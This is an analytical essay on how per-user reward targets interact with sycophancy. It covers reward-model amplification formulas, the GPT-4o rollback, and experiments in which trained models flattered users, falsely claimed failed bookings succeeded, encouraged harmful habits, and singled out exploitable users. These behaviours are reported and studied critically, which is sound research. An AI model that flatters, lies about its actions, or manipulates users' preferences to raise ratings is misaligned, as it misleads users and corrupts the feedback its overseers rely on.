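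A system can also be wrong about a user's aims, and it could easily justify correcting users by assuming they have noble ones. Asking the student whether she wants comments on the argument or only on the wording would often be more reliable than any estimate of her informed preferences.

Her aims may also conflict. She wants a sound argument, but she also wants to go to bed, and neither logic nor the criticism of Hume settles how much sleep she should give up for the essay. The system was justified in contradicting her because she was missing information. If she reads the second answer, understands the example about Rome and still asks for the tidier wording, that justification no longer applies. The system still shouldn't tell her that the argument is valid, because it isn't, but she can decide whether to hand it in.

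## What a per-user target does with a user's liking for agreement

The student preferred the answer that called her invalid argument convincing. Suppose this was mainly because she likes being agreed with, not because it was late, and that she rates answers higher when they take her side, whether she is asking about an essay or a quarrel. Under a per-user target, this liking for agreement helps determine which answers are good for her, just as a liking for short answers would. By this standard, pandering to her makes an answer better, and a system improves as it learns to pander more.

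*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A developer with a pooled target can describe it as a measurement problem. If the target is how accurate and useful an answer is, the raters' liking for agreement is a bias in the data, and scores that reflect it are wrong. Under a per-user target, the user's liking for agreement can't bias the scores, because the scores are supposed to reflect what the user likes. A pooled target also counts liking for agreement as part of quality if it is defined as whatever raters favor on average, but a developer doesn't have to define it that way.

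### When agreement is a fault

A system should agree with a user who says that Lyon is in France, so counting how often it agrees doesn't measure sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an automated grader that accounts for whether the user is right. It gives each claim in the user's message one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. A language model then gives the answer an agreeability score on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6). The grader flags *inappropriate agreement* when an answer fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim is also a fault, but it doesn't trigger this flag.

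The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples, and it matched labels that experts had agreed on for 92.9 percent of another 99. The three judges were study authors who had discussed the cases they disagreed about, so the first figure may be somewhat too high.

None of the seven labels depends on what the user favors, so a developer who measures sycophancy this way already has a second standard, whatever the reward model's target is. The labels still leave room for a relational view of some questions, because the grader doesn't have to classify claims about faith, values or private experience as true or false.

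### How much people favor agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. Chatbot Arena contains the votes of real users who compare two answers on a public website. For HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset on which Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from per-user terms. The table compares the agreeability of the preferred answer with that of the other answer. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more agreeable, minus the share in which it is less agreeable.

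| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Many pairs are ties. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer wins about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a little over 52 percent in Community Alignment, so the preference is fairly weak. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of HH-RLHF, also found that no single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the reward model in that study also favored truthful answers.

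Part of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people may prefer a yes where yes is correct. On valid factual claims, the margin in favor of the more validating answer is +14.5 percent in HH-RLHF, +14.2 percent in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 percent in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it is +23.4 percent in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 percent in HH-RLHF and −2.3 percent in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters favored validation more strongly when the user was wrong about how to treat people than when the user was right about a fact, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less validating answer when the user was wrong about how to treat people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement.

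Their conclusion is fair for the three datasets together, but it is less reassuring about per-user targets. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to what a per-user reward model would learn from, since its voters are users choosing for themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Someone whose question contains a misconception usually shares it, and may prefer the answer that repeats it simply because they believe it. A per-user target needs ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira et al. haven't tested the conjecture, and the datasets support it only in part. The margin on invalid moral claims is much larger for Chatbot Arena's real users than for the crowdworkers who imagined being users, but the overall margin is larger for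 the crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in their topics, answers and instructions.

Experiments show a liking for agreement more directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves on the side of a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be wrong, but didn't know about this verdict. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. In the three experiments, those who got sycophantic replies judged themselves 62, 43 and 25 percent more in the right and were 28, 21 and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends.

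In an earlier version of the paper, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants still rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in both, and their stated likelihood of using the system again was 13 percent higher. Under a per-user target, that 9 percent would be a real improvement in quality. The score would not include the judgment of the other person in the dispute, who might otherwise have received an apology.

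The live chats are imperfect evidence that users like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the system to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so many participants may have disliked the second version because it condemned them without good reason. A system that weighed both sides might have pleased people more than either version. The imagined disputes offer a fairer comparison because the critical reply followed what most people thought. The quality gap there was also 9 percent.

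Users seem to differ in how much they like agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who notice a system's flattery and resent it. Some of them stop conversing with the system and use it only for practical tasks. The paper doesn't establish how common such users are in general. In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much sycophancy raised participants' opinion of the system. But each participant received only one kind of reply, so the experiments can't show which individuals would have preferred the other kind.

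### How training magnifies a small preference

A slight preference for agreement in the scores can greatly change a system's answers. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens in an idealized case, where the developers maximize the reward but penalize the system for moving away from its original behavior. Write π_base(y|x) for the probability that the original, or base, system gives answer y to prompt x. The trained system gives this answer with probability

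π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z,

where β is how hard the developers push for reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let p be the share of the base system's answers that agree with it. The rest correct it. Training then changes the share of wrong agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree, and m₀ is the average over the answers that correct the claim. All the other quantities are positive, so wrong agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller. For small β, comparing the average scores of the two kinds of answer is enough.

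Suppose β is 2, so that training multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by e^(2r) before rescaling. The base system wrongly agrees 20 percent of the time, and every correction scores 1. For Carla, who likes being agreed with, wrong agreement scores 1.5. The agreeing answers get a total weight of 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.02, and the corrections get 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.91. After training, the system wrongly agrees with Carla about 40 percent of the time, since 4.02/(4.02 + 5.91) ≈ 0.40.

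Dan wants to hear about his mistakes, and for him wrong agreement scores 0. The agreeing answers have a weight of 0.2, against the same 5.91 for corrections, so wrong agreement falls to about 3 percent. If a pooled reward model scores wrong agreement at 0.5 for everyone, wrong agreement falls to about 8 percent for both users. The per-user target gives Carla five times as much wrong agreement as the pooled one does, but gives Dan less than half as much. It counts a taste for correction toward quality just as it counts a taste for agreement. In the factorized model of Lee and colleagues, weights can't be negative, so if one aspect tracks agreement, the model can ignore that aspect for Dan but can't penalize it. To represent his taste for correction, the model would need another aspect that tracks correction.

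The effect of per-user training on total wrong agreement depends on how many users are like Carla and how many are like Dan. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Carla would choose wrong agreement over a correction 62 percent of the time, and Dan 27 percent. If three users in ten are like Carla and the rest are like Dan, wrong agreement is chosen in 37.5 percent of all comparisons, and a pooled model that fits this share gives it a score of about 0.5. Pooled training then leaves 8 percent wrong agreement. Per-user training leaves 40 percent for users like Carla and 3 percent for users like Dan, an average of about 14 percent. The seven users in ten who are like Dan get more honest answers, but total wrong agreement rises, and most of it goes to the users who like it best.

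These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the developers push four times as hard for reward, wrong agreement with Carla rises to 93 percent. If the base system wrongly agrees only 1 percent of the time, the original pressure raises that rate to just 2.7 percent. The second increase is small because p(1 − p) is small when the base system almost always corrects the claim, so this kind of training has little to amplify.

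Average scores can also mislead. Suppose that, for some user, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5, but the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.75, less than the 1 for corrections. But m₁ is 0.9 × e + 0.1 × e⁶ = 42.8, while m₀ is e² = 7.4, so wrong agreement rises from 20 to 59 percent. A reward model trained on only a few dozen of a user's choices may mistakenly give some answers scores like this, and training would then make those answers more common.

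Shapira and colleagues checked the condition on public reward models, which score answers the same way for everyone. For each of many prompts in which the user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On these prompts, when the researchers had a system write several answers and picked the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the other prompts it decreased, as expected from the condition.

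They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing wrong agreement, which is ln(m₁/m₀)/β when this is positive and zero otherwise. For Carla, it is ln(e³/e²)/2 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from her score for wrong agreement makes it equal to her score for a correction, so the system goes on wrongly agreeing with her 20 percent of the time. Dan needs no penalty. But Carla's penalty doesn't reflect any of her preferences. The developer applies it because her claim is false, so applying it means giving up the pure per-user target.

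The penalty also requires a way to tell agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with one who is right, and the example assumed that the scores could already do this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, suggest that it is difficult. They took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in about 24 to 63 percent of cases. They tried to remove the part of the models' internal representation that corresponds to agreeing with the user, but this couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A per-user model could also fail to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. If it learns only that Dan dislikes agreement, it may reward a system for contradicting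 him when he is right.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

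Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI describes the thumbs ratings as one of several signals for a model shared by all users, so the episode does not test per-user rewards. It does illustrate a limit of per-user targets. Under such a target, if the people in the trial preferred the new answers, those answers were better for them, and the expert testers' unease reflected only the experts' own tastes. To call the launch a mistake, a developer would need either a standard other than users' preferences or a reason to rely on their preferences at some other time.

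OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promises more personalization, because no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Training on each user's thumbs ratings would be an odd remedy for sycophancy, but the post mentions features such as custom instructions and a choice of personalities, which provide different evidence about what people want. Carla may give flattering answers a thumbs-up for months and still never choose a personality labeled "flatterer". Her ratings and her settings would then support different values of r_u, and the developer couldn't choose between them just by accepting that quality is relative to Carla.

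### Profiles in the prompt and rewards for individuals

The largest experiment on personalization and sycophancy varied the information models received about the user without changing their training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. The messages concerned facts, morals, the user's opinion of herself, her work, or the nature of AI. Fourteen models answered them with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

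A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the cause isn't simply the presence of a profile. Prompt length isn't the cause either, because a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model it tested. It adds that a personalized system can take account of how users see themselves and still offer constructive guidance instead of mirroring them.

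Nobody trained these fourteen models on a reward for the invented user, so the 6.97 points don't measure the effect of a per-user target. The messages were also written to elicit sycophancy, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But it suggests that a developer can't avoid sycophancy toward individuals just by keeping a common reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may favor whichever opinion a prompt expresses. A pooled reward model can then learn to reward agreement with users on either side of a question, and a profile gives the system more clues about which side a user is on.

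A limited search found no study that trains reward models on individual users' choices and then measures sycophancy. The closest, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compares eight personalization methods on three datasets. On a general benchmark of chat quality, reasoning and safety, the resulting reward models' scores fell by up to 20 percent for safety and reasoning. These declines are a reason for caution about per-user training, but they don't clearly show that it increases sycophancy. Two of the datasets use simulated users. In one of these, the users differ in their preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and none particularly wants to be agreed with. A reward model fitted to their choices could get worse at judging safety because it was trained on a narrow set of examples.

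Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the reward. They had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and "user-centricity". Under the user-centricity instructions, an automated judge rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation," wording that is close to a per-user target. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with instructions that emphasized the value and another with instructions that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88 percent when the instructions emphasized the values and 36.93 percent when they emphasized the opposites. With neutral instructions it was 37.89 percent. For all 20 values, emphasizing the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing its opposite, and the difference was largest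 for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The judge also followed the same instructions for every user. So the experiment shows that telling a judge to reward deference to users can increase wrong agreement a little. A reward fitted to Carla's choices might increase it much more, and one fitted to Dan's might reduce it. Testing this would require recording real users' choices on prompts that contain false claims, training a reward for each user, and grading the resulting answers for accuracy.

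### Whether the index should be the informed user

A relationalist can reply that the target should be indexed to an informed version of Carla, so that an answer is good for her if she would favor it if she had the relevant information. This follows the informed-preference accounts that allow a system to correct the student. If Carla likes an answer because she thinks the system checked her claim and found it true, she should stop liking it once she learns that the claim is false. Flattery would then lose its high score, and quality would still be relative to her.

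Color relationalism has no close equivalent of the reply that replaces the user with an informed user. Learning about the laboratory lighting would change what Sally infers, not how the tomato looks to her. What people favor depends much more on what they believe, so the reply relies on a difference between favoring something and its looking red.

Some evidence suggests that information about the system would make a difference. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants called the sycophantic system "objective" and "fair" about as often as others said such things of the critical one, so many of them apparently thought they were getting an independent opinion. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, sycophancy also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the response made no significant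 difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. But the reply requires people to know something else, which is that the system had instructions to take their side whatever they had done.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but they didn't test this. After collecting the ratings, they told each participant in the live chats which kind of system he or she had used. Asking for a second rating then would have tested the relationalist's reply with little extra work.

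The size of any shift in a user's scores would matter too. Suppose Carla learns that her claim is false, and her score for wrong agreement falls from 1.5 to 0.5 while her score for a correction stays at 1. Training on these informed scores would make the system wrongly agree with her 8 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. If her score for wrong agreement fell only to 1, the rate would be 20 percent, the same as before training. We can't learn either informed score from her ordinary ratings, because she gives them while she still believes the claim.

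A developer could show Carla the evidence against her claim and let her choose again. But the developer would need to know that the claim is false, which doesn't depend on the user. The developer could use the grader's validity labels, or something like them, to identify where agreeing with Carla is a mistake. Her informed preferences would then determine how bluntly to correct her and whether to acknowledge her point of view first. On contested or value-based questions, there may be no such fact to show her, and she might still prefer agreement even with all the available information.

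A user's liking for agreement could survive even a clear factual correction. Imagine a singer who has entered a recording in a competition and can't withdraw it. She asks whether she was in tune, and a pitch meter shows that she was flat throughout the second verse. If she knew this and had to decide what her anxious, uninformed self should hear during the two weeks before the results, she might well choose to hear that it was fine. The false answer is then good for her even on the informed index. A relationalist can accept that some flattery is good for the people who receive it. A developer who wants the system to tell her the truth, or at least not to lie, needs a reason that doesn't depend on what she would favor.

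## What to do when the system shapes the preferences it is scored on

Carla liked being agreed with before she used the system, but a system can also create that preference. Someone who gets praise for every draft may come to expect it and then rate honest comments lower than she would have at the start. A *shaped preference* is one that the system helped produce. Under a per-user target it counts as much as any other preference, so the system can raise its score by changing the user instead of improving its answers.

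Cohen discusses perceivers whom somebody or something has altered, and his verdicts on them deal with part of this problem, even though the objects in his theory, such as tomatoes, don't change the people who look at them.

### Sally's coffee and the tomato that bypasses the eye

The experimenter who tricked Sally with unusual lighting could instead have drugged her coffee, so that an unripe tomato looked red to her in ordinary light. Cohen holds that the tomato really is red for Sally as she now is, but that it isn't simply red. On his two-layer account, "simply red" means red for perceivers much like her in ordinary conditions, and the drug has made her unlike her usual self. By the same reasoning, flattery might be good for a user whose taste has changed, without being simply good.

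This verdict depends on the drug being unusual. If it never wore off, Sally's drugged state would eventually become her usual one, and if the whole town drank the coffee, she would see color much as her neighbors do. The unripe tomato would then apparently count as simply red. Cohen himself objects to letting majorities decide, because surgery on enough people could then stop phenol from being bitter, and his objection seems to apply here too.

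A relationalist can avoid this result by defining a color by the responses people actually have now, which philosophers call *rigidifying* the definition. "Red" then means "looks red to people as they are today", and it keeps this meaning when we talk about other times. If everyone drinks the coffee tomorrow, unripe tomatoes will look red to everyone but won't have become red. Cohen's phrase "perceivers pretty much like ourselves" could be read this way, although he doesn't use rigidification in his paper on error.

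But tomorrow's people can also fix "red" by their own responses. They will call the unripe tomato red and be right in their sense, as we are right in ours. With color, not much depends on which sense anyone uses. But a developer who fixes a user's quality target by her actual present responses has to choose a date, and the system may give her quite different answers depending on that choice.

Cohen's other case is a tomato that uses telekinesis to make itself look green. He calls this appearance an error but admits that a relationalist could accept it as correct. On a relationalist view, things have different colors in dim light and in daylight, so perhaps the tomato is green for anyone close enough for its telekinesis to work. In a footnote he adds a second tomato with the same power, which is unripe and would have looked green anyway. He thinks seeing this one as green is plausibly an error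 too, even though green is the right color.

For Cohen, then, how an experience came about can discredit it, whatever its content. It is harder to discredit shaped preferences this way. In vision we know the usual route, which runs from the light through the eye to the cortex, even if, as Cohen allows, there may be no sharp line between usual and deviant routes. People acquire preferences through practice, argument, habit, imitation and praise, with no single usual route. A rule against bypassing the normal channels also wouldn't exclude flattery, since a user reads it on the same screen as honest comments.

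### Answers that change the person who scores them

In the case of color, no process changes perceivers because the change improves a score. Growers breed tomatoes to look red, but nobody selected Sally's tomato for how it looks to her, and nothing keeps adjusting her eyes to make it look redder. When developers train a system on a user's ratings over many sessions, however, they reward it for any change that raises the ratings, including a change in the user.

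Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this in formal terms. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which an action changes the state of the world and a fixed function gives the reward. In their version, the action can also change the person whose evaluations supply the reward. The probability of what happens next is

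T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

At step t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the system does, and θ_t is the user's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her score for the step is R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Since θ_{t+1} depends on a_t, today's answer affects how she will score tomorrow's. If a developer maximizes the sum of her scores, an answer that lowers today's score can still increase the total by changing her so that her later scores rise by more than today's falls. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes answers more common when high totals follow them, whatever the reason.

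In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. The second exposure offsets the first, so with at least three steps, converting Bob maximizes the sum of his scores. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it, maximizing the sum leads to the switch whenever the horizon is long enough.

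The original Bob and the converted Bob want opposite policies, so no policy is best by both of their standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*. They also point out that the influence may seem welcome if the story is changed, even though the mathematics stays the same.

Retraining can also create this loop, without any planning across sessions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a platform whose users choose among a model's outputs. The platform trains the next model on the chosen outputs, either alone or mixed with real data, and exposure to the outputs can then change what users prefer. Each new model thus learns from choices that earlier models may have influenced. The score for an output x is ⟨w_t, φ(x)⟩, a weighted sum of its features like the one in the factorized reward models, except that the weights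 depend on the round t.

### Ten weeks of comments on a novel

Nadia, an invented user, is writing a novel and asks a system to comment on one chapter a week for ten weeks. Honest feedback scores 0.6 each week and doesn't change her taste. Flattery scores 0.4 in the first week, but its score rises in equal steps as she gets used to it, reaching 0.9 in the tenth. By then she has lost patience with criticism and would give honest feedback 0.1. The table shows the ten-week total for each kind of feedback.

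| Preferences used for scoring | Honest feedback | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Current: her taste in each week | 6 | 6.5 |
| Initial: her taste in the first week | 6 | 4 |
| Final: her taste after ten weeks of flattery | 1 | 9 |

A developer who keeps updating r_u from Nadia's latest ratings scores the system by her current preferences. Carroll and colleagues find that recommender systems that maximize total clicks do the same. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar standard for AI agents, counting an error whenever the agent's action differs from the best one under the user's preferences at that moment. This is sensible if someone has a new favorite drink, but the error count is the same whether the user changed by herself or the agent changed her.

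Under Nadia's current preferences, flattery leads by half a point, entirely because her preferences changed. By her original taste, ten weeks of flattery would have earned 4 points, so the change added 2.5. Which one leads also depends on how many weeks the developer counts. Honest feedback leads by 4.8 to 4.76 after eight weeks, and flattery leads by 5.6 to 5.4 after nine.

Training the system to maximize only its next score can still lead it to flatter Nadia, even though honest feedback scores higher in the first week. Training involves trying out answers, and under the Bradley–Terry formula she would choose flattery over honesty 45 percent of the time in that week. If her patience with criticism falls as steadily as her taste for flattery grows, two flattering answers are enough to put flattery ahead in the third week, at 0.51 to 0.49. A system that maximizes only its next score will flatter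 her from then on. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so in that case a longer horizon reduces the incentive for bad influence.

The case for final preferences is that people often judge better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles scoring by final preferences, since raters judge an answer after it has had the chance to persuade them. But this approach gives a system the most freedom to influence its judge. After ten weeks of flattery, Nadia would prefer it by 9 to 1, but after ten weeks of honesty she would still prefer honesty by 6 to 4. Carroll and colleagues' own formula scores each course by the preferences of the user it produces, so flattery still wins, 9 to 6.

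Scoring by initial preferences gives the result most people would want for Nadia. Now suppose Omar is learning algebra, and the system can give him either finished solutions or hints. Finished solutions score 0.6 each week. Hints start at 0.4, because they are hard work, and rise to 0.9 as he learns to solve problems himself and comes to enjoy it. By the end he would give a finished solution 0.1. Omar's table is identical to Nadia's, with hints in place of flattery, so his initial preferences favor finished solutions by 6 to 4. Indexing quality to initial preferences therefore protects Nadia from flattery, but it also stops Omar from learning to like algebra.

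### Training on user feedback since 2024

Even if the scores would reward a system for changing its users in this way, real systems may not do it. In the best-known experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then repeated the process with the new model. The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of users: people with a destructive habit who wanted support, people booking tickets or tables, people wondering whether to try something harmful,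 and people asking about politics.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and theft if the user wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told the simulated user, who couldn't check, that it had made the booking. It left out the risks when a user asked about taking up smoking or gambling. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after training.

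Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the first group harder to exploit. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their profiles and treated everyone else properly. Those profiles described the users as gullible or dependent, but the model could also learn from an arbitrary clue. In a version where half the users were exploitable, it learned to tell them apart by favorite color, the only difference between the profiles: exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out during the conversation who was exploitable, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

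The remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped with the destructive habits and the political questions. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking instead. Standard sycophancy tests mostly showed no change after training, and when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

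The experiment is direct evidence about training on user feedback, but it doesn't show that such training changes what people like, because the simulated users rated answers according to fixed prompts. Williams and colleagues say their models exploited flaws in the users' feedback, and they reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. The closest they come to a changed preference is the advice about harmful actions, where a user who went ahead had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation higher, but they admit that this setup was unrealistic. They also note that a model can exploit a user's particular weaknesses but usually can't do the same to a paid rater, because it knows nothing about the rater. They expect the problem to be worse if developers adapt a model to each user.

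Work from the two years since then is closer to real use, but it still doesn't settle this point. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report that misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences, though they too rely on simulated people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines feedback from real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The paper suggests that people would come to regret some of these interactions, but that the ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the system.

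*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly deployed a model for conversations with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, collected data from its use, updated the reward models and trained a new version, between July 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators. Signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, only helped to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The exception was version 12, for which users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. A reward model trained on user traffic gave this version a win rate of 70.7 percent, while one trained on internal traffic gave it 43.7 percent. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, so the score went up even though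 users had not come to like the answers.

Their figures also show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. A model from September 2024 predicted 72.5 percent of the annotators' choices in the latest batch of its training data, but only 56 to 58 percent in three later batches. The annotators' tastes may have changed, or the conversations may have become different, and the accuracies are consistent with either. A seven-day test is also too short to detect a change like Nadia's.

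*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measure how participants' beliefs and behavior change after they talk to an AI system about public policy, finance or health. But a limited search found no study that trains a system on real users' ratings and then tests whether the training changed what those users prefer. Nadia's numbers therefore illustrate what a per-user target would reward, and nobody knows how common users like her are.

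### Freezing a taste and limiting its change

A developer worried that the system will shape Nadia's preferences could fit r_u to her first-week ratings and never update it. But people's preferences also change for other reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to individual participants' moral judgments over several sessions. For participants whose preferences were unstable, the models' errors increased over time in three of the four settings tested. If Nadia takes a writing course and comes to want harsher criticism, a frozen target will keep rewarding the comments she used to like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personalization that targets the preferences a system has currently inferred, because it ignores later changes in the user or in society.

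A system can still influence the user when its target is frozen. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system scored on this initial preference will encourage him to become one, and will keep encouraging him even after he becomes a poet and hates it. Updating the target occasionally may not help someone like Bob, who will ask for more conspiracy theories.

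A less rigid approach is to score answers by the preferences Nadia would have had without the system. These would include the effects of the writing course but not those of the flattery. The developer could estimate such preferences on average by withholding personalized answers from a random group of users and tracking how their tastes develop, but this wouldn't show how Nadia herself would have changed. This approach also serves Omar badly, because he would never have learned to enjoy hints without the system.

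Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require choosing among a user's selves. A system may influence the user only if every version of the user it could bring about considers its policy at least as good as doing nothing. This would permit a language tutor whom the student is glad to have from beginning to end. In the examples of Nadia and Omar, the option that leaves their tastes unchanged can stand in for doing nothing. Flattery fails because the original Nadia scores it 4 and the unchanged option 6, and hints fail for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings, inaction may be the only policy that passes.

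*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes *bounded influence*, which means limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. At each step, the developer measures the distance between the person's preferences under the system and what they would be under a baseline policy, and caps the total. In Nadia's case, flattery and honesty score equally once flattery's score has risen by 0.1 and honesty's has fallen by 0.1. A cap just below this would let her taste change a little but prevent flattery from becoming her favorite. The same cap would prevent Omar from coming to prefer hints. A higher cap would allow both changes, because it limits the amount of change regardless of its kind.

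### When a changed preference still counts

The scores don't distinguish Nadia from Omar, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to consider how their preferences arose. Jon Elster calls this the problem of *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. He hasn't examined his desires and chosen to give one up, as a Buddhist might. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks such adaptation happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting what one can't have.

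Elster uses such cases against the utilitarian idea that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted without limit, any action would end up satisfying them, and the idea would give no guidance. The same is true of a per-user target that uses final preferences. If ten weeks of any kind of comment were enough to make Nadia score it 0.9, then flattery, honesty and random insults would all earn the same 9 points.

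The fox's new preference is suspect partly because it formed without his noticing. This applies to Nadia, who never decided to start needing praise, but it may also apply to Omar. Few people notice when they begin to enjoy algebra or olives, and we don't usually think less of the enjoyment for that. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, including some that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. Bruckner distinguishes the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them.

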